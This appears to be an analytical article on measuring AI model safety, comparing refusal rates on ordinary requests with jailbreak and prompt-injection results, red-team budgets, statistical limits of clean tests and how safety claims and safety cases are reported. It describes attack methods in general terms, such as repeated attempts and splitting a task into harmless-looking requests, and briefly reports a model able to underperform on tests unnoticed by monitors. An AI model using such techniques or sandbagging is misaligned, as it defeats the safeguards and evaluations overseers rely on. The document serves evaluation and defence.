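| GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity | September 2026 | Safety score of 0.983 on user chats | 59% of jailbreaks refused | Not given | Off |
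| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | September 2026 | Safety score of 0.970 on user chats | 91.5% of jailbreaks refused | Not given | Off |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a layered defence | November 2026 | 90.0% of plain harmful requests refused | 45.0% of goals broken | 10 attempts per goal | On |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the same defence | November 2026 | 98.0% of plain harmful requests refused | 11.7% of goals broken | 10 attempts per goal | On |
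| Qwen3Guard-8B, a safety classifier | 2025 | 91.0% of published prompts labelled correctly | 33.8% of new prompts labelled correctly | One attempt per prompt | Tested alone |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 0.3% of direct harmful requests answered | Up to 99.4% answered | – | – |

Each team chose its own goals, attackers and graders, so differences between rows from separate studies mean little. Comparisons are useful within a row or between two rows from the same team.

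### False alarms in traffic and hours of attack

Anthropic's work on classifiers has the clearest design because it matched the evidence to the question. It used user traffic to measure how often the classifiers blocked people unnecessarily, and long red-team programmes to measure how hard they were to get past.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes programs trained to screen what users send and what the model writes. Language models wrote the training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. Anthropic invited people to spend two months testing an early version for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but this version also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

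Anthropic then built a version that was practical to use. In a sample of 5,000 user conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. It also cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, Anthropic tested this version in a week-long public jailbreaking challenge. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal jailbreak.

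The 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak and the 0.38-point figure come from different versions of the system, so quoting them together would be misleading. The version that went 3,000 hours refused too much, and someone broke the version with the 0.38-point figure.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates each reply in the context of the preceding conversation. A first check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second check that uses more compute. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

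The successor clearly causes fewer false alarms, but it is less certain that it is also harder to break. If it were exactly as hard to break as its predecessor, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 1,700 hours of attack would still produce none about 63% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the break rate, calculated as in earlier sections, is lower for the predecessor, even though it was broken. One break in 3,700 hours suggests a rate below one per 780 hours, while none in 1,700 hours suggests only a rate below one per 570 hours. The predecessor's limit is lower because people attacked it for longer, though the two groups of attackers may have differed in skill.

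The traffic figures are useless as evidence of resistance to attack, because a classifier that never blocked anything would add no refusals and would score better on that measure than both of Anthropic's systems.

### Worse on user chats, better on jailbreaks

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

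The order was reversed on the production cybersecurity chats mentioned earlier, where Sol scored 0.983 and Astra 0.970. Someone with only those scores would have judged Sol slightly safer and had no reason to expect a gap of more than 30 points under attack.

The difference on user chats is small, and an average safety score isn't a refusal rate. The jailbreak tests may also overstate Astra's resistance to jailbreaks if their prompts, like those in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set, were aimed at earlier GPT models.

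Both scores measure the model alone, without the safeguards included in the product that customers use. OpenAI presents the rise from 59% to 91.5% as an improvement in the model itself. For Sol, it had put more work into the safeguards around the model, including classifiers that examine the model's internal activity. With those safeguards in place, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol, even though the model alone had failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's jailbreak requests. The UK AI Security Institute did find universal jailbreaks, so the safeguards made attacks harder but not impossible.

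OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic therefore mostly measures how the model treats users OpenAI trusts. An attacker whose account had not been flagged would get the same treatment as those users until OpenAI noticed.

### Two tests of prompt injection

Both models also underwent the two prompt-injection tests described earlier, OpenAI's internal one and Gray Swan's. OpenAI used its own automated attacker and reports the average share of attacks resisted per query. Gray Swan drew attacks from its public competitions and reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts.

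We can roughly compare them with the repetition formula. If one query counts as one attempt, the internal average sets an upper limit on the share of scenarios that 15 attempts should break.

| Model | Resisted per query, internal test | Maximum implied for 15 attempts | Broken within 15 attempts, external test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.23% | 44% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 3.1% | 8.5% |

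Sol's external result is below its maximum, as we'd expect when some scenarios are harder than others. Astra's is nearly three times its maximum, which differences in difficulty can't explain because they only lower the share of scenarios broken. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra must have succeeded in at least 0.6% of attempts, compared with 0.21% for OpenAI's, even though Astra had its safeguards on in the external test.

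A likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker it also used for the internal test. A model trained against one attacker can remain weaker against others. Astra did better than Sol on both tests, but someone who relied on the internal one would have expected a much larger improvement than Gray Swan found.

### One attempt and ten attempts against the same defences

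*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* reports three scores for each of eight set-ups, so the same systems can be compared on plain requests and under attack. The set-ups are two small open models, each tested without a defence and with each of three defences. A self-reminder tells the model to keep to its safety rules. Spotlighting marks the user's message as data rather than instructions. The layered defence does both, then has the model check its own reply before releasing it.

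The first score is the model's refusal rate on 200 plainly worded harmful requests. The other two are attack success rates on 300 harmful goals, first with a single fixed prompt for each goal and then with an attacker model that had ten attempts.

| Set-up | Plain requests refused | Goals broken, one fixed prompt | Goals broken, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no defence | 88.5% | 34.0% | 74.3% |
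| Qwen, self-reminder | 89.0% | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 89.5% | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen, layered | 90.0% | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama, no defence | 96.5% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 99.0% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 95.0% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Llama, layered | 98.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Eight set-ups make 28 pairs. Ranking the set-ups by plain refusal rate puts 25 of those pairs in the same order as the ten-attempt attack, and ranking them by the single fixed prompt matches on 26. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because more than half of the pairs compare a Llama set-up with a Qwen one, and Llama was the harder model to break. When the four Qwen set-ups are ranked by plain refusal rate, each differs from the next by a single request out of 200, so their correct order could easily be luck.

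With the layered defence added, Qwen refused a net three more of 200 plain requests, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. In the attack tests, the same defence caused attacks to fail on 88 more of the 300 goals.

The fixed prompts also hid an important difference between two defenses on Llama. Attack success rates were similar under spotlighting (7.0%) and the self-reminder (8.0%), but an attacker with ten attempts broke almost twice as many goals under spotlighting as under the self-reminder. A developer could not have corrected the fixed-prompt score with a standard multiplier, because allowing ten attempts multiplied the success rate by between 2.0 and 4.6.

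Most of the rise seems to come from more attempts. The researchers repeated the attack on Qwen for 100 of the goals without letting the attacker read any replies.

| Goals broken out of 100 | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Ten attempts, replies hidden | 70 | 41 |
| Ten attempts, replies visible | 72 | 48 |

With the replies, the attacker achieved two more goals in one case and seven more in the other, but either gain could be due to chance. Similarly, in the Gemini experiment described earlier, an attacker that could see its previous attempts at first did no better than independent repeats. For a weak attacker like this small open model, a developer could estimate much of the danger by sending many varied prompts, but a skilled person may learn much more from a refusal.

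The ten-attempt figures are also minimums, because an attacker with 100 attempts would presumably succeed on more goals and the equipment was modest. One consumer graphics card ran the attacker and the target, at about four minutes per goal, and a smaller laptop card ran the grader.

Larger studies find the same direction of change. In *CART*, a paper on a red-teaming system from Microsoft Research, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) compared replaying fixed prompts with a search that concentrates on whatever has failed so far. The search found a higher failure rate in every model with a fixed baseline. They warn that these rates don't show how often the models fail in real use, because the search deliberately targets each model's weaknesses. The choice of models to write and judge the attacks also affected which weaknesses the search found.

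*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12 published defences it tested, although the majority of the 12 were originally reported to have rates near zero.

### Prompts that a safeguard had not seen

A safeguard that did well on one test can fail on a second, even if nobody tailored the second test's prompts to it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) gave 1,445 prompts to ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that label a request as safe or unsafe. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but Young wrote 145 new ones, usually with a professional-sounding pretext. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, labelled 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

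Young suspects contamination, meaning that the public prompts were in the guardrails' training data. That would explain why the guardrails scored high on those prompts and low on the new ones. But the new prompts may also have been harder, and the test can't separate the two causes. The public collections also had a larger share of harmless requests, which a guardrail can get right just by letting them through, while only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless.

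Even so, the drop is far larger than the margin of error for the new prompts, which is about eight points. A company that had bought Qwen3Guard because of its public score would have expected it to miss about one prompt in eleven, but it missed two in three of the new ones.

IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 points. Young argues that this gap should count for more than overall accuracy when people choose a guardrail. The gap is a good warning sign but a poor target by itself, because a guardrail that did equally badly on both sets would have no gap. The score on new prompts is more informative for choosing a guardrail than either the gap or overall accuracy. Despite its small drop, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was also one of two guardrails that sometimes wrote harmful content in reply to prompts they were supposed to label.

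### Harmful requests from real users

Most of the plain requests so far came from test writers. Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, instead took harmful requests from its own traffic. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests about cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy that a model should refuse. It gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) working as agents in a sandbox without internet access. Another model judged whether they had helped.

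| Model | Complied, per run | Complied at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 15% | 28.8% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% |

Repetition alone nearly doubled the average success rate. If every request had had the same chance of success, five runs would have raised M3.1 Flash's rate from 44.2% to 95%, so its failures must be concentrated on some requests, while it refuses others fairly reliably. Someone whose request is in the first group can succeed by repeating it, without a jailbreak.

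Models that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing, and a grader who read only the final reply would have recorded an ordinary refusal.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second of the 15, complying in 8.4% of runs. A month earlier, FAR.AI's *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% of requests under attack.

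Kimi therefore has two different scores on requests without an attack, 0.3% and 8.4%. FAR.AI asked about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which developers train hardest against, while 凤凰网 reports that models in Arena's test were more willing to help with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). Arena also tested what the models did with tools. Neither score could have been used to predict the 99.4% under attack. Kimi's second place may still be accurate, because other open models could be just as easy to break, but it isn't evidence of strong resistance.

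### Whether tests put models in the same order

A buyer who has to choose between two models may not need to know exactly how often each one fails. It would be enough for the plain test to pick the model that holds up better under attack. Statisticians often measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

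A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a τ of 0 means they put half of the pairs in the same order, as two random rankings would on average. If no models tie, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared the rankings of 24 models on existing safety benchmarks with their rankings on newly generated prompts. The new safety prompts were based on a database of real AI incidents. For the combined safety score, the rank correlation (τ) was −0.016, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

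The cause was the mix of tests in the old score. Seven of its nine tests check whether a model refuses harmful prompts, and two check whether its output contains harmful language. Models that did well on those two tended to do worse on the new prompts. With only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670, meaning about 84% of pairs were in the same order. The old refusal tests therefore predicted the new ones moderately well.

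A second problem is that widely used safety tests are saturated. Deniz and colleagues found average scores of 97.5% in one collection and at least 99% in another, which leaves little room for differences between models. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the smallest model scored 93.8% on the new prompts and the largest scored 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 points. The gap on the old benchmarks was 1.1 points.

These results show how models handle new wording more than how they handle repeated attempts, because nobody revised the prompts in response to the model being tested. The researchers also favoured prompts on which models disagree. This helps to distinguish the models but makes the scores themselves hard to interpret, since easy and impossible prompts are underrepresented.

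Sheahan and Carroll found the highest agreement. They compared two rankings of 11 models from several companies, one based on WildChat, a public collection of user conversations, and the other on Petri, an automated audit from Anthropic. In Petri, a model invents long conversations designed to bring out deception, help with misuse, resistance to oversight and other serious problems. The rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

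This is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats, while Petri is designed to elicit bad behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also affects what a model does when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mainly on common faults that also appear in WildChat, such as agreeing too readily or hiding uncertainty.

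The second explanation seems more likely, because agreement was much weaker within individual kinds of failure. For each of 18 categories, OpenAI's models were ranked by their failure rates on WildChat and again by their failure rates in live use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, even though both came from ordinary conversations. Averaging over many kinds of failure can produce a stable ranking of overall quality that is unreliable for any particular danger. Comparing only Petri's rarest and most serious findings would better test the first explanation.

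In any case, a Petri test differs from an attack by a determined person with one forbidden goal. The experiment by Kapoor and colleagues described earlier did use jailbreaks. The two Qwen models looked about as safe as Llama on plain requests, but under jailbreaks they were the least safe of the four models tested.

*Toward a safer future* (2026), an announcement from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduces an index that could provide a larger check. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so disagreements over policy should matter less than in many older benchmarks.

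The total is a weak guide to worst-case safety because it mixes different abilities, a problem that *SSP-Bench* identified. Suppose an index averaged five scores. A model with 99% on four plain tests and 40% under attack would get 87.2, and one with 87% on all five would get 87. The first would rank higher despite failing under attack more than four times as often. Readers concerned about attackers need to see the adversarial score separately. Comparing how models rank on that score with how they rank on the other four would show directly how well the plain tests predict performance under attack.

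Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open models without any safety classifiers, reasoning that a motivated attacker would use them that way. This is a sensible way to compare the risk of misuse, but it means a commercial model can rank above an open one because of its classifiers, even if the underlying model refuses no better.

Two tests that both involved attacks found OpenAI's model more resistant than Google's, although the attacks, models and measures were all different. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported in July that FAR.AI broke Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro but failed to break OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One matching pair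 is weak evidence, but it fits the UK institute's view that resistance depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into safeguards, which may change slowly from one release to the next.

### Predicting rank and predicting level

A plain-request score gives a reasonable first guess at which of two models will hold up better, if it measures refusals and the models don't all score near 100%. Under those conditions, *SSP-Bench* ranked about 84% of pairs correctly, though it tested new prompts rather than a persistent attacker. The guess is least reliable for two leading models with similar scores, a choice buyers often face. Sol and Astra differed by 0.013 on user chats, but a jailbreak test reversed their order and separated them by 32.5 points.

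The score sets only a minimum for the level of risk. An attacker can always send the plain request, so attacks can achieve at least the share of goals that plain requests do. M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3% of Arena's requests at least once in five runs, which is enough to conclude, without red-teaming, that it offers little protection against people who want those things.

A high refusal rate on plain harmful requests does not limit how often attacks can succeed. Llama with a self-reminder refused 99.0% of plain harmful requests, and an attacker with ten attempts achieved 16.3% of its goals. Kimi K3.1 Pro answered only 0.3% of direct requests, but the attack success rate reached 99.4%. The goals and attackers differed, but the attack success rates were far apart even though both models refused about 99% of requests made without an attack.

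## How safety claims should be stated

Claims about a model's safety in ordinary use and under attack need separate evidence, and a developer can prevent confusion by stating them separately. A reader told only that "the model refuses 99.7% of harmful requests" could easily conclude that an attacker would fail 99.7% of the time.

### A claim about ordinary use

The ordinary-use claim should include how often the product fails and for which users. The table shows a rewritten version of the 99.7% figure for the first section's invented model, which gave six harmful answers in a million requests. The other details are also invented.

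| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Product | Consumer chat app, model version 4.2, all safeguards on |
| Dates | 1 to 28 October 2026 |
| Filters | Text requests from users who share their data; no business customers |
| Sample | 1,000,000 requests drawn at random, at most one per conversation |
| Failures | 6 harmful answers, each confirmed by a person |
| Grader error | The grader finds about 90% of harmful answers |
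| Failure rate | 6.7 per million (95% interval 2.4 to 14.5) |
| Expected failures per day | 133 in 20 million such requests (49 to 290) |
| Void if | The model, system prompt or classifiers change, or the share of harmful requests doubles |

The rate is 6.7 per million instead of 6 because the grader misses a tenth of harmful answers. The interval treats that miss rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat wider. The daily figure of 133 harmful answers is included because readers may dismiss 6.7 per million as almost nothing. The daily figure covers only the kind of users in the sample.

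The developer can still publish the refusal rate if it also gives the counts and estimates how many harmful requests its search missed.

The last row matters because a developer knows when it has changed a classifier but may not notice that its users have changed. The developer can watch for a measurable trigger, such as a doubling in the share of harmful requests.

### A claim about attack

The attack claim should describe what the attackers wanted, what they had to work with and how far they got. This example is also invented.

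| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Protected harm | Usable instructions for making any of 20 listed chemical weapons |
| Access | Paid accounts; attackers see replies and block messages but not the model's internals |
| Skill | Six professional red-teamers, two of them chemists |
| Budget | 400 hours and $20,000 in model fees |
| Safeguards | All on; each account ban costs the attacker two hours |
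| Best result | One method that worked for 7 of the 20 weapons, found after 130 hours |
| Testers | Two outside firms, both free to publish |
| Expires | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the system changes or someone reports a better method |

The developer should report the most successful attack, because an attacker who finds a method that works will keep using it. An average over all 400 hours would obscure that method by including the many attempts that failed.

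A safety claim should first state what harm the safeguards are meant to prevent, because people can otherwise disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes such a disagreement in June 2026. Shortly after Claude Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Readers can judge a dispute like this only if the developer specified the harm beforehand.

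In prose, the two invented claims would replace the original sentence like this:

> In October 2026, our chat app gave harmful answers to about 7 in every million text requests from users who share their data, or roughly 130 a day. Separately, two outside teams spent 400 hours and $20,000 trying to get chemical weapons instructions from the app with all its safeguards on. Their best method worked for 7 of 20 weapons. This second result expires on 1 March 2027.

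Either claim can become false while the other stays true. If someone posts a better jailbreak, the attack claim will no longer hold, but the October failure count will still be correct. If more people start asking for harmful things, the ordinary-use claim may be out of date even though the app is no easier to jailbreak.

### What OpenAI's caveats leave open

The GPT-6 Astra system card includes several caveats that help readers avoid misinterpreting its results. Besides the warnings already described about the Production Benchmarks and the safeguards missing from the jailbreak tests, OpenAI cautions that its tests of how the model treats users under 18 don't measure how often failures occur in typical use. It also advises against comparing scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and test prompts change.

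With these caveats, the scores support the conclusion that Astra generally did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on the same tests. They don't support either of the two claims, because the benchmarks don't measure how often Astra fails in ordinary use, and the jailbreak tests don't measure how hard the finished product is to break.

The card's overview is less precise. OpenAI writes there that Astra responds more safely than Sol to "challenging requests drawn from production and adversarial human red-teaming". This combines requests from ordinary users with requests from people trying to break the model, so readers can't tell how much Astra improved on each.

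OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers comes closest to an attack claim, because it sets an attack budget and the attackers differ from those OpenAI used in training. To complete the claim, OpenAI would need to estimate how much time or money a person would need to make that many attempts, repeat the test with the safeguards on, and say when the result expires.

OpenAI stated in its earlier post that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests. A journalist who shortened this sentence could turn the figure into a refusal rate for all cybersecurity requests. The sentence should also give the number of prompts, the margin of error and how much effort went into the attacks.

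### "No critical severity jailbreak"

In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". The sentence appears in the cybersecurity section, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about biology.

The definition of "critical" determines what the claim rules out. In a draft severity scale, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total of the four scores places the jailbreak on one of five levels, from "none" to "critical", and Anthropic can raise the level but not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

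Anthropic's statement would therefore be true whether it had found no jailbreaks or several at the second-highest level, "high". A powerful jailbreak that took months of specialist work and is known only to a trusted tester would get no points for being easy to find. This scoring makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but such a jailbreak could still be very useful to a well-funded attacker.

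A severity rating needs a date because the level can also fall while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4Shell software vulnerability. The example assumes that no other tool could find it in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today, every scanner detects the vulnerability, so the same jailbreak would rank at the lowest level.

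The evidence in the card is more informative than the statement. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from the model alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted use and that in the other ten the testers had split a task into harmless-looking requests. In four of those ten sessions, the testers ended up with a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

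Those four sessions count as successful attacks if the safeguards were meant to stop people who use Fable 5.1 from ending up with an exploit, but not if they were meant only to stop Fable 5.1 from writing exploits by itself. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. Testing the weaker model without Fable 5.1 would settle whether that is true.

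Seventy-four hours is also a short time to test. Although the testers found no universal jailbreak, similar testers might still find one every 25 hours on average. A second firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts without getting anything it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, and both were dual-use. To turn these results into an attack claim, Anthropic would mainly need to add the highest severity level anyone had found and an expiry date.

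The card's 99.53% harmless response rate for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai comes from Anthropic's own set of test prompts, so it can't serve as the claim about how safe the model is in ordinary use.

### How far a clean test should shift belief

Suppose a developer's old model gave harmful answers to 1% of a certain kind of prompt, and the developer says the new model has halved that rate. A test then finds no harmful answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much this result should increase our confidence in the developer's claim.

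The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under each of two possibilities. If the rate is still 1%, the chance that *n* independent tests are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. If it has fallen to 0.5%, the chance is 0.995ⁿ. The ratio is

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.99}{0.995}\right)^n$$

After 138 clean tests, the first chance is 25% and the second is 50%. The clean result is twice as probable if the developer is right, so the odds in the developer's favour double. Someone who started at even odds should be 67% confident that the rate has halved. With 137 tests the odds fall just short of doubling, so Kaur's figure of 138 is correct.

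Rarer failures take many more tests. When the claim is that a small rate *p* has been halved, multiplying the odds by *k* takes about 2 ln(*k*)/*p* clean tests. Kaur gives these figures:

| Original failure rate | Clean tests to double the odds | To multiply them by 10 | To multiply them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

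The right column depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, a regulator who starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe should require the test size in the last column. That size is ordinary for a rate of 1%, but for a rate of 0.01% it is more than 40 times the size of the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed.

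AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the original rate was 1%, a run with no failures multiplies the odds by about 14. If it was 0.1%, the odds rise by only 30%, and if it was 0.01%, by less than 3%.

After a run of 520 prompts with no failures, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/520, whatever the original rate was. The exact calculation gives one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass the whole test 59% of the time. The developer can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below one in 174 on prompts like these.

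Kaur uses these results to argue against people who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. When failures are common, a modest test provides strong evidence, and Kaur points out that with 520 prompts and a 1% rate, a clean run provides more evidence than a single failure. But even one failure is evidence that the rate has fallen, because we would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%. One failure multiplies the odds that the rate has fallen by about 7, compared with 14 for a clean run. With 520 prompts, one failure counts against the developer's claim only if the original rate was below about 0.27%.

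As Kaur explains, one failure can also matter because it shows that the model can produce the harmful answer. A run with no failures, however large, is very weak evidence that it can't.

These calculations apply to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Without a further reason to connect the two, a benchmark result with no failures does not limit how often the model could fail in ordinary use. Kaur adds that the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, which nobody can check without a large public collection of real attacks.

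### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

For an attack claim, an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each in response to the last reply, has run only one test, because the prompts aren't independent. Kaur calls the whole effort a campaign and warns that counting its prompts separately is the most likely way to misuse these formulas in a developer's favour. The 6,500 requests that Trajectory Labs sent to Fable 5.1 therefore count as far fewer than 6,500 tests.

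A failed campaign can be strong evidence of safety if the team would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against a safe one. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. Its failure is nine times as probable if the model is safe (90% versus 10%), so one failed campaign multiplies the odds of safety by nine. A second team breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones. Its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so five independent failures by that team raise the odds less than one failure by the first.

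A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a red team's failure reassuring. The developer also needs to know how often the team breaks systems that are safe enough, which is hard to measure. The developer can measure the attack success rate by having the team attack a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur writes that developers almost never report the result.

Developers often leave out basic counts too. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and tests. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported four flagged prompts out of 328, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can work out the share of prompts that led to a flagged response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur's proposed reporting form has 22 entries, most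 of which a developer could fill in from records it already has.

### Where the two claims fit in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. It starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

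Their top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk above a chosen threshold. It rests on three others: that the assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route, that the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from this route below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

To support the second of these, experts write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer records how many requests each person has gotten answered after each hour of work. The developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned, without actually banning them, and adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account.

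The developer then estimates the yearly harm:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,w(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *w*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the risk by making attempts take longer. If reaching a given chance of success takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant and jailbreaking adds 90 days, it takes 120 days with safeguards, and fewer people will persist that long.

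Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and anyone who finishes has a 1% chance of success. If finishing takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant and half would persist that long, the assistant leads to 0.1 successes a year. If finishing takes 120 days with a protected assistant and only one in 20 would persist that long, it leads to 0.01. If novices without any AI would succeed 0.004 times a year, the protected assistant adds 0.006. These numbers are invented, but they show that an attack claim needs a budget in hours, because without one the developer can't calculate how many people the safeguards would stop.

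This calculation does not use the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. Traffic could help the developer check whether the experts' requests resemble what people ask, and perhaps estimate how many people make such attempts. The ordinary-use claim belongs in a separate part of the safety case that deals with everyday harm, such as bad advice to people in distress. There, the developer can multiply the failure rate by the number of requests and the average harm per failure, without estimating how persistent an attacker would be.

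Clymer and colleagues also suggest how to keep an attack claim up to date. Their hypothetical developer keeps the red team working after release, pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them. If the estimated risk is heading towards the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is soon enough. A one-month response would be too slow if someone could cause the harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

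The May 2025 safety case describes its risk calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Some of its assumptions may also be out of date. It argued that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that when researchers pushed Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI didn't find that Astra does this on its own, but a developer who reused the 2025 argument would need new evidence that models can't fake good behaviour well enough to pass.

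### What regulators and testers ask for

The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) already requires much of what an attack claim should contain. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers who sign to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers. They must justify why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for people getting around the safeguards, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

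They must also describe how they ran and scored their tests, what access and resources the testers had, and where the safeguards fall short. For each relevant test, they must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs. If no independent outsider tested the model, they must explain why. They must update the report when one of the listed conditions occurs, and usually every six months for their most capable models.

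The chapter also calls for information on how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it, but the reporting requirements don't specify a failure rate for ordinary use or a common unit for attack budgets. A developer could therefore comply and still describe its evidence in terms that nobody can compare with another developer's. The European Commission says that the signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. This taskforce could agree on shared definitions. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that developers can choose another way to comply with the underlying law, which the Commission could enforce from 2 August 2026.

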